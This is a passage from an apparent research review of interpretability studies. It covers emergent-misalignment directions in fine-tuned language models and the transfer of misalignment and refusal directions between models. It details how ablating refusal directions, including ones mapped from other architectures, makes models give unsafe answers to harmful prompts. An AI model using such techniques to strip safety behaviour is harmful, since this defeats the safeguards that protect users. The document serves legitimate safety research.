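A small overlap could still matter if the activations extend a long way along the donor's direction. At a cosine similarity of −0.04, ablation could double the target's misalignment coordinate only if the activation extended about 25 times as far along the rest of the donor's direction as along the target's, with the appropriate sign. At −0.10, the most negative value at any layer, the ratio would need to be about ten. This is possible because some directions have a large average coordinate on every prompt. If that is the case here, mean ablation would remove most of the effect.

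Alternatively, the insecure-code direction may help restrain misaligned answers in the medical model. A researcher could test this by ablating the same direction in the original Olmo model. If misaligned answers appeared there too, the direction would be supporting ordinary safe behaviour, whether or not it was specifically connected to the medical fine-tuning.

The direction might also capture a difference between code and prose because of how it was built. Drake and Eberstadt found that models fine-tuned on insecure code often answer ordinary questions with code. If the Olmo donor did this, and its aligned answers contained more code than its misaligned ones, the difference in means would point partly from code to prose. Deleting that component from a medical model could have many different effects.

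The remaining possibility is that general damage to the model caused the rise. The measure excludes incoherent answers, so they can't explain it, but a milder disturbance could weaken the model's safety training while leaving its text fluent. Comparing against control directions matched for variance would help rule this out.

### The data-dependent reading

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that emergent misalignment depends on its training data and should be studied as data-dependent. Their main support comes from a separate experiment in which they predicted which questions would produce harmful answers. They ran the base model on the fine-tuning prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to receive more harmful answers. The average Spearman correlation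 was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the base models.

That correlation is probably higher than it would be for individual prompts, because it uses averages over bins of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer for each model. More importantly, it explains which prompts produce misalignment without ruling out that a common direction causes it. All the fine-tunes could depend on one direction that becomes more active when a prompt resembles the training data.

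Experiments on data format bear more directly on the dispute. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and the aesthetic preferences as functions that return the same content, and turned insecure code into conversations that recommend it. With content roughly constant, the code versions produced less misalignment in every comparison, by 52.5% on average. Format therefore affects how much misalignment spreads to ordinary questions.

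Besides changing the format, however, the rewriting may have lowered the share of tokens that teach harmful advice, because a function contains a lot of text that has nothing to do with medicine. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which found emergent misalignment more brittle than earlier work implied, recommends controlling for response length and training data distribution for this sort of reason.

Format can also determine when misalignment is visible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless data. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. These answers became more frequent as the share of insecure code increased. If the insecure-code Olmo model behaves similarly, its answers to ordinary questions may be a poor source for extracting its misalignment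 direction. A direction extracted in a coding context might be more or less similar to the medical one than a direction extracted from those answers.

### An independent test in Qwen

Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar transfer test, also on a fully fine-tuned model. Ablating the medical model's own direction roughly halved its misalignment, while ablating a random direction had almost no effect. They report that ablating a direction from an insecure-code fine-tune of the same base model failed to reduce the misalignment, and they do not mention an increase. The result supports Li and colleagues on the narrower point that the insecure-code direction can't substitute for the medical one, although it comes from a single training run.

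In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt added an insecure-code direction to a model fine-tuned on secure code, and 67 of 2,000 answers were misaligned, compared with 1 of 2,000 for a random direction of the same length. So a direction can induce misalignment in one fine-tune even if it is useless for removing misalignment from another.

Their comparison of directions complicates the idea that format determines what the fine-tunes share. Ordinary cosine similarity can be high just because activations vary much more along some axes than others, which pulls many directions toward those axes. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. It reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. After whitening, the most similar pair was insecure code and medical advice, at 0.27, while the three pairs of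 advice datasets ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. For comparison, directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

If format were the main factor, the advice datasets should have been the most alike. But whitened similarity may not be the right guide to ablation, because ablation acts on the original coordinates. If two directions both lie near the same highly variable axis, ablating either one will remove some of the same information, even if they have little else in common after whitening. Unwhitened similarity is therefore more useful for predicting whether an ablation will transfer, while whitened similarity is more useful for judging whether the models share something specific to misalignment.

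The training method may matter too. Drake and Eberstadt found that, on the same insecure code, LoRA moved the model's activations toward the misalignment direction and produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning moved them away and produced 0.3%. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved them away, so the reversal seems to come from the method rather than the harmful data. The successful transfer in Qwen2.5-14B used LoRA and the failed one in Olmo used full fine-tuning, so the two studies differ in training method as well as format. Training method can't explain the differences among the cosine similarities in Olmo and Qwen2.5-32B, where it was always the same.

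### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common components instead of a common direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tune. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tune into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activation toward the direction. The same three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for every fine-tune.

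To test whether the heads affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the base model's outputs while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

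The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers. The 95% intervals for all three differences between the selected and random heads excluded zero, and coherence did not fall. Each rate comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts.

Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune into another. Setting those heads to their base-model values had reduced the target model's preference for misaligned answers, and they measured what share of this drop the copied outputs reversed. The average share ranged from 0.59, when the medical model's outputs were copied into the financial model, to 1.19, when the sports model's outputs were copied into the medical model. The heads therefore seem to be partly interchangeable, at least when the models score fixed answers.

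Some of the overlap in heads may come from the procedure, because the three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Since the models read identical text, their directions would be somewhat similar even if fine-tuning had changed the models in different ways. A benign medical fine-tune was available, but the paper doesn't report which heads ranked highest in it. That comparison would help show whether these heads respond to misalignment or to any fine-tuning on advice. This problem affects the replacement results less, and they are good evidence that advice-trained models with a common base depend on some of the same components.

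### Shared and specific structure in Llama

In a 2025 draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter found less agreement among advice models. Hunter compared steering vectors from six misaligned fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from three research groups. The vectors from two medical models by different groups had a cosine similarity of 0.853, and those from a financial and a sports model had a similarity of 0.746. But similarities between the medical pair and the other pair were weak or negative, unlike the 0.77 between medical and financial directions in Olmo. Each vector came from the layer that worked best in its model, which may have lowered some of the similarities.

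The other two models were Hunter's own, one trained on profane but otherwise helpful answers and the other on malicious data. The medical and profanity vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.235. Even so, steering with Hunter's vectors was 57–64% effective in the advice models from another group, while steering in the opposite direction was only 12–15% effective. Hunter concludes that there are several independent mechanisms, although the draft also describes a dominant shared component that explains 60–80% of the similarity structure.

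The asymmetry is hard to interpret because the models differed in both data type and research group. The advice models may just be easier to steer. These were steering experiments, so they don't show which vectors the models depend on, but they give another example of directions that have related effects despite little or negative similarity.

### What common ancestry explains

When fine-tunes of one base model share a misalignment direction, it is most likely because the base model already had it. When Soligo and colleagues added the direction from a larger medical fine-tune to the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model, up to half of its answers became misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* took its subspace from the same model before any harmful fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt also detected a misalignment direction, with an AUROC of about 0.89, in a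 Qwen2.5-32B base model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

These studies therefore show only that several fine-tuning runs drew on similar structure inherited from their shared base model, which is not convergence in the sense of the previous section. This is still a finding about fine-tuning, because the runs could have produced misalignment in unrelated ways.

A direction can also fail to transfer between fine-tunes of the same base model. The base model presumably contains many directions that can make its answers worse, including ones for carelessness, hostility and fictional villains, and different datasets may strengthen different combinations of them. If so, Soligo and colleagues' successful transfer from harmful medical advice to harmful sports advice is compatible with Li and colleagues' failed transfer, which used a donor trained on insecure code. The Olmo result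 is evidence against a universal misalignment direction, but models trained on harmful advice could still share one.

It is less clear whether data format marks the boundary. The medical direction was much closer to the aesthetic-preferences direction (0.80) than to the direction from the same medical content written as code (0.46), which supports a boundary based on format. However, medical advice and aesthetic preferences share little besides being conversations, so part of the 0.80 could reflect conversational style rather than misalignment. The 0.46 also shows that content still affects the direction when the format changes. The whitened similarities in Qwen and the separate clusters in Llama suggest divisions that don't follow format.

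The medical dataset that Li and colleagues wrote in two formats would allow a more direct test of whether format limits transfer. A researcher could take the direction from the model trained on the code version and ablate it in the model trained on the advice version, then do the reverse. For comparison, they could also ablate each model's own direction and control directions matched for variance. If format limits transfer, each direction should work in its own model and in others trained on the same format, but much less well in the model trained on the other version of the medical data. Repeating the ablations in the original model, and with the coordinate along the direction set to its mean instead of zero, would show whether any rise in misalignment comes from giving the coordinate an unnatural value or from removing something that normally keeps the model safe.

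## Transfer between models with different architectures

Separately trained models generally don't share coordinates, even when they compute the same thing, as the twin with shuffled coordinates showed. Their activations may also differ in size. Zamba2-7B's activations have 3,584 entries and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096, so a direction from one can't be used directly in the other. To ablate one model's direction in the other, a researcher must first fit an alignment map, and how they fit it limits what the ablation can show.

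### Two kinds of alignment map

To fit a map, researchers run both models on the same prompts and record two activations for each prompt, *x* from the donor and *y* from the target. They then use least squares to find the matrix *W* and constant vector *b* that minimize the total squared error between *Wx* + *b* and *y*. This map can stretch some directions, shrink others, and send several donor directions to the same target direction.

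A rotation is the more restricted option. Researchers find the best one by a method called Procrustes analysis, which usually allows mirror reflections too. If the columns of *X* and *Y* hold the paired activations, the best rotation is

R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ = YXᵀ

Singular value decomposition splits the matrix *YX*ᵀ into a rotation, a set of stretches Σ, and another rotation. Multiplying the two rotations without the stretches gives *R*.

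Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give a reason to consider rotations as maps between models. Each transformer block divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before using it. If we stretched the stream along one axis, activations pointing in different directions would grow by different factors, and after the division no change to the later weights could undo the stretch. Later weights can undo only rotations and uniform scaling. This argument fixes the angles between directions within one model, but Murphy and Brostow acknowledge that it can't show that two separately trained models are related by a rotation.

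Researchers were already using fitted maps to transfer steering vectors between models in 2025. Huang et al. and Lee et al. used least squares, while Oozeer et al. and Alan Chen et al. used affine or nonlinear maps. A mapped vector can steer a model it didn't come from. Whether that means the two models share a concept depends on what the map learned from the prompts used to fit it.

### How a fitted map can return the target's own direction

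Suppose a researcher fits a least-squares map with a constant on both harmful and harmless prompts. On each prompt, the map makes an error

r = y − (Wx + b)

Least squares guarantees that these errors sum to zero over all the prompts. They also sum to zero when we weight each error by any entry of *x*, and therefore by any linear function of *x* plus a constant.

Let the label *c* be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and suppose that *c* is such a function of the donor's activations. Weighting the errors by *c* keeps only those on harmful prompts, so those errors add up to zero by themselves, and the errors on harmless prompts must do the same. The map is therefore exactly right about both class averages. Writing μ₁ and μ₀ for the donor's averages on harmful and harmless prompts, and ν₁ and ν₀ for the target's, we have

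Wμ₁ + b = ν₁ and Wμ₀ + b = ν₀

Subtracting one from the other gives

W(μ₁ − μ₀) = ν₁ − ν₀

The left side is the donor model's difference in means after mapping, and the right side is the target model's own difference in means. Ablating the "transferred" direction then amounts to self-ablation in the target model.

In a small dataset, the label is almost always an exact linear function of the donor's activations, for the same reason that a flexible map can fit randomly paired tokens. This only requires the donor to have different activations for different prompts, so it can happen even if the donor doesn't represent harmfulness.

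Here is an example with three prompts. The donor's two entries record only how many sentences and how many commas a prompt contains.

| Prompt | Donor's activation | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Harmless | (2, 3) | (1, 2) |

The donor's difference in means is (4, 1) − (2, 2) = (2, −1), and the target's is (5, 1) − (1, 1) = (4, 0). The map that fits all three prompts sends (1, 0) to (2, 0.5) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), so it sends (2, −1) to (4, 1) − (0, 1) = (4, 0). The transferred direction therefore matches the target's harmfulness direction exactly, even though the donor only counts sentences and commas.

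The problem remains when the label is only roughly linear. If the target's activations on the fitting prompts differed only along its own harmfulness direction, the map's outputs would also vary only along that direction, and the map would send almost any donor direction to it. Real activations vary in other ways too, which weakens this bias toward the harmfulness direction but doesn't remove it.

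### Ridge regression, rotations and held-out concepts

Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the squared error. This shrinks the least-squares weight along each donor axis to a share *s*/(*s* + λ), where *s* is the total squared extent of the fitting activations along that axis. If λ is 100, the map keeps 91% of the weight where *s* is 1,000 but only 9% where *s* is 10. The equality above then holds only approximately, but the mapped direction will still be close to the target's own if the two classes differ mainly along one of the donor's strongest axes. Shrinking every axis equally would not change the effect of ablation, because ablation ignores a direction's length.

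A rotation does better because it keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so it can't map many donor directions onto one target axis. It can still map any single direction to any other, and a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts dominates the activations of both models, the best-fitting rotation will line up the two differences, even if the models have little else in common.

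The strongest protection is to fit the map on prompts that don't involve the concept. If none of the fitting prompts are harmful requests, the map has no difference between harmful and harmless prompts to match. The mapped direction is then correct only if harmfulness relates to everything else in the same way in both models. The drawback is that such prompts may barely determine where the map sends the harmfulness direction.

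### Refusal across four kinds of model

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested transfer between models that move information between tokens in different ways. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are transformers, which use attention. Falcon-Mamba-7B and Falcon3-Mamba-7B are state-space models, which carry a running state from one token to the next. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model with a different update rule, and Zamba2-7B combines Mamba layers with occasional attention.

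The refusal direction in this transfer test, like Gupta and colleagues' input-based direction, came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may represent harmfulness more than refusal. The researchers fitted a ridge map on a shared set of harmful and harmless prompts, used it to map the donor model's direction into the target model, and removed the direction there. They then used Llama Guard, a judge model, to count the target model's unsafe answers to harmful prompts.

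| Donor and target | Nothing removed | Target's own direction | Transferred direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
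| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The transferred direction raised the unsafe rate far above the random control in all six cases. Removing the target's own direction, the positive control for the transfer test, also raised the rate every time. With 200 prompts per condition, the gap between 36.5% and 41.5% is about one standard error. The judge matched the consensus of two human raters on 94.8% of the answers both had rated, but all of those answers came from Falcon-Mamba.

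These results are good evidence that the mapped directions affect refusal in the targets, but much weaker evidence that the donors contributed anything, because the prompts used to fit the map came from both classes. The published formula has a penalty and no constant term, so the equality derived above needn't hold exactly, but the fit still biases the mapped directions toward the target's own direction.

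### What the random control tests

As a control, Bosco and Srinivasan sent a random donor direction through the same map, removed its component along the target's refusal direction, and ablated what remained. They removed that component because even random directions, once mapped, had cosine similarities of up to 0.515 with the refusal direction, far above chance.

The adjusted control is a reasonable test for general damage. Because it has passed through the map, it should lie largely along axes where the target's activations vary, unlike a random direction drawn directly from the target's space. Its small effect shows that deleting a direction of this kind is not enough by itself to stop the target from refusing.

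The adjusted control can't show whether the map imported the concept, because the adjustment removes the random directions' similarity to the refusal direction, which is the evidence we would need. A random donor direction contains no information about harmfulness, so if it has a similarity of 0.515 to the refusal direction after mapping, the map must have produced that similarity. By the overlap formula, ablating a direction that close to refusal would remove about 27% of the refusal coordinate (ignoring the activation's extent along other axes). Bosco and Srinivasan report that the transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral had looked non-specific with unadjusted random directions. They treat this as a flaw in the control, but we would also expect it if part of the transferred effect came from the map.

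A better test of the donor's contribution would be to scramble the donor's internal weights, so that it still gives each prompt a distinct activation but has no learned concept of harm, and then repeat the whole procedure. If the mapped direction still stopped refusals in the target, the original transfer would be little evidence about the original donor.

Another of their experiments does suggest that some information came from the donor. They gave two methods the same small set of labelled target prompts, with 4 to 64 prompts in each set. One method used the prompts to fit a map for a direction that the donor had learned from many more labels. The other used them to compute the target's own difference in means. On a category of harm missing from those prompts, the mapped direction's AUROC was 0.032 to 0.046 higher. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared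 with 62.8% for the target's own direction. A map that merely returned the target's direction from those few prompts would have given no advantage. Because the experiment tested detection, it doesn't show how much of the ablation effect came from the donor.

### When the borrowed direction has the larger effect

Removing Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction from Llama made 79.0% of Llama's answers unsafe, compared with 50.5% when Llama's own direction was removed. This difference does not show that Falcon-Mamba's direction represents Llama's refusal concept better than Llama's own direction does.

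The target's own difference in means is an estimate, and it isn't the direction with the largest possible effect. If refusal occupies several dimensions, a mapped direction may cover more of them. It may also include an axis along which the target's activations extend far. In that case, as shown earlier, ablation can push the refusal coordinate past zero. The unsafe rate would then rise because of the larger intervention rather than a more accurate direction.

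Incoherent output can also raise the measured unsafe rate. In a separate test that used a rotation, Bosco and Srinivasan removed Falcon-Mamba's direction from Mistral and got an unsafe rate of 92.5%, but only 3.0% of the answers were coherent, and the judge had counted nonsense as compliance. They had used a removal strength suited to Falcon-Mamba, and they excluded this result from their case. Plain projection has no strength setting, so what they call removal isn't always the ablation defined in this report.

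Incoherence is less likely to explain Llama's 79.0%. Where the transferred direction had the larger effect, between 77% and 100% of answers passed the coherence screen. Even if 23% of Llama's answers were incoherent and the judge counted all of them as unsafe, 56% would remain, above the 50.5% for Llama's own direction. The same calculation for Mistral leaves 37%, so incoherence could explain the smaller gap between the transferred direction and Mistral's own.

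### The same test with a rotation

Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the transfer into Falcon-Mamba using a rotation instead of the ridge map. Removing the rotated direction made 44.0% of answers unsafe when the direction came from Llama and 45.0% when it came from Mistral, close to the 41.5% from removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction. All the answers were coherent.

The rotation worked only after the researchers standardised each entry of the activations. A rotation fitted on raw activations gave directions whose cosine similarity to the target model's own was 0.68 from Llama and 0.35 from Mistral, and removing those directions had little effect. After standardisation, the similarity was 0.998. Rescaling the entries, rotating them and scaling back is not a pure rotation of the original space, so the models' activation spaces differ by more than a rotation and are less alike than the study's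 wording suggests.

They argue that a rotation cannot create a direction, so the match proves a shared representation. But the prompts used to fit the rotation again came from both classes, and a rotation can align the two models' class differences even if their representations have little else in common. As their main check, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with the donor reading one prompt and the target another. A harm probe carried over by that rotation had an AUROC of 0.33, against 1.00 with the correct pairs. So the rotation needs correct pairs, but shuffling all the prompts also pairs harmful ones with harmless ones. Shuffling within each class would be more informative, because if the probe still transferred, the fit would have needed only the class of each prompt.

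They also held out one of eight categories of harmful prompt at a time. On the hardest category, the rotated probe's AUROC was 0.75, against 0.78 for the target's own probe, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.99 across categories. They take this to rule out a map that had only found the target's own axis, since such a map would contain no information about which categories are hard. I think such a map would produce the same correlation, because two nearly identical probes would do badly on the same categories. The fit also still included harmful prompts from the other seven categories, so the experiment didn't test whether the probe transfers when the fit includes no harmful prompts.

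The results for the other two architectures were more mixed. The figures below pool three runs with different prompts and random directions.

| Target and place of removal | Nothing removed | Rotated Llama direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

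In RWKV-6, a random direction alone made about a third of answers unsafe, so much of the effect may be general disturbance. The confidence intervals for the two directions didn't overlap, so some of the effect was still specific. The rates also depended heavily on the scoring method. A phrase-matching script put them at 28.3% and 0.7%, because the altered model often opened with an apology and then complied or fell into repetition.

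For Zamba2's Mamba output, the first strength Bosco and Srinivasan tried gave unsafe rates of 100% for the transferred direction and 85% for the random one, with many broken answers in both conditions. They then chose the largest strength at which at least 80% of answers with the transferred direction stayed coherent. The gap doesn't depend on that choice, because at a lower strength, where all the answers were coherent, the rates were 60.0% for the transferred direction and 5.0% for the random one. At the attention output, the intervals for 16.7% and 8.9% overlapped slightly, and they don't treat that result as decisive by itself. Removing Zamba2's own direction at the same place would help show whether the transfer failed or the model's refusals depend little on its attention output.

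### A readable quantity that refusals did not need

State-space models clearly illustrate the gap between a probe reading a concept and the model using it. At each token, Falcon-Mamba computes a step size that controls how much the token changes the model's running state. On harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording and structure, a probe on the step size detected harm with an AUROC of 0.95. Probes on two other quantities that control the state reached 0.79 and 0.78, and a probe on surface features alone reached 0.54.

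Bosco and Srinivasan then replaced the step size with a constant, so it could no longer carry information about the prompt. The model refused 23 of 24 harmful prompts, compared with 22 before, and a probe on the layer's output still detected harm perfectly. The step size is therefore not necessary for refusal. With so few prompts, the test could have missed a small effect, and the model may carry the same information by several routes, as in the two-entry example. Even so, mapping a harm probe into the step size and finding that it classified prompts well would not have shown what controls refusal.

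Codestral-Mamba, a code model also in the study, resembles the hypothetical donor described earlier, which recognises harmful requests but answers them anyway. A probe on the model detected harm with an AUROC of 1.00, yet the model rarely refused. Adding its refusal direction did not produce refusals at any strength that left the text coherent.

### Misalignment directions that failed their controls

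*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* reported a more negative result for transfer between model families. It tested four small transformers, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, fine-tuned on the same insecure code. The misalignment direction was the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' average activations at the last layer, and a map fitted by ridge regression converted it from one model to another.

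The experiment subtracted a multiple of the direction instead of projecting it out. It measured how many of the 115 answers contained code or referred to insecure programming. This "code spillover" is a narrow proxy for misalignment, and 15 of the 115 prompts were already about coding.

Subtracting a model's own direction substantially reduced spillover in all four models, for example from 83 answers to 32 in Llama. Three of the four passed the study's specificity rule described earlier, while Gemma failed against one random direction and passed against three others. Subtracting a direction transferred from another model clearly reduced spillover in 6 of the 12 ordered pairs, but all six failed the rule.

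| Donor and target | Spillover before | Spillover after | Controls failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | random, wrong source or layer |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | all three |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | all three |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | random, perpendicular |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | all three |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | all three |

Gemma's direction removed 43 cases of spillover from Qwen, more than the 38 that Qwen's own direction removed. But a random direction removed at least half as many as Gemma's, so a transferred direction can have a large effect that isn't specific to that direction.

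Random directions had almost no effect on Llama when their length matched that of Llama's own direction, but they had a large effect at the same layer when their length matched that of a direction mapped from Qwen. The most likely explanation for the failures is that the mapped vectors were much longer, and subtracting any vector of that length disrupted the model. Ablation by projection would avoid this problem because it ignores the vector's length, so the same mapped directions might look more specific in that test.

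The results may also depend on where the intervention is made. The subtraction appears to act only on the last prompt token at the last layer, where it can directly change only the first token of the answer. A large change in almost any direction might stop an answer from opening with code. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this particular transfer than against the idea that the four models share a misalignment concept. In the derivation's worst case, where the map is fitted on both the original and the fine-tuned activations, every mapped direction should come close to the target's own. The results don't look like that case, because half of the pairs showed no real effect.

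The paper's other control, a Qwen model fine-tuned on secure code, showed no separation from the original model (accuracy 50.0%, effect size 0.0). This supports the claim that the insecure-code direction reflects content, but an effect of exactly zero is odd because almost any fine-tuning should shift activations a little.

### Steering with concepts left out of the fit

Murphy and Brostow's experiments come closest to solving the fitting problem, because they tested their rotations on concepts that played no part in the fit. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text:

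v = Jᵀu

Here *u* holds the word's output weights, and *J* describes how a small change at that layer alters the final activation, averaged over many texts. A rotation was fitted on the vectors for 6,000 words and tested on 300 words with different stems. The tests covered 56 ordered pairs from 17 language models in five families.

Adding a rotated vector at a middle layer made the intended word the model's top choice among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the model's own vector and 91.7% for a vector mapped by ridge regression. Adding a vector also changes the scores of other words, and pushing a model toward "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The rotated vector's side effects had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the model's own vector, compared with 0.85 for ridge and about zero for a rotation fitted on shuffled words. Allowing each model's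 axes to have different scales removed most of the difference between the rotation and ridge.

The match in side effects is stronger evidence than a large effect on one outcome, because a generic disturbance wouldn't reproduce the pattern across thousands of other words. However, the test words weren't fully independent of the words used to fit the rotation. The fit excluded words with the same stem but kept words with closely related meanings, so a rotation fitted on "puppy" and "cat" already contained some information about where "dog" should go.

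In a smaller experiment, Murphy and Brostow tested concepts further from the words used to fit the map. They extracted vectors for seven personality traits from four instruction-tuned models and moved them between models with rotations fitted on activations for single words, excluding the trait words. Across 12 ordered pairs of models, the mapped vectors shifted every testable trait in the right direction, with 57% of the effect of the target model's own vectors (interval 38% to 78%). This is better evidence that the models share relations between concepts than a near-perfect match from a map fitted on the concept itself.

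The language models were all transformers, but other tests used models that differed more. Rotated word vectors from language models raised the matching class in image classifiers trained without text. The effect was only 23% of that from the classifiers' own vectors, and about two-thirds of the gain also went to related classes. Between video classifiers, including a convolutional network with no attention, rotations steered the target model to the intended action on an average of 48–68% of clips, depending on the group of models, compared with at most 0.2% for shuffled pairs.

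All of these experiments added vectors rather than removing them, so they share the limits of other steering results. Those limits matter especially for word vectors, which Murphy and Brostow chose for their effect on the output. A further experiment could fit a rotation only on words, use it to move a trait vector into the target model, and then project that vector out. This would test whether the target model depends on the vector, without using the concept to fit the rotation.
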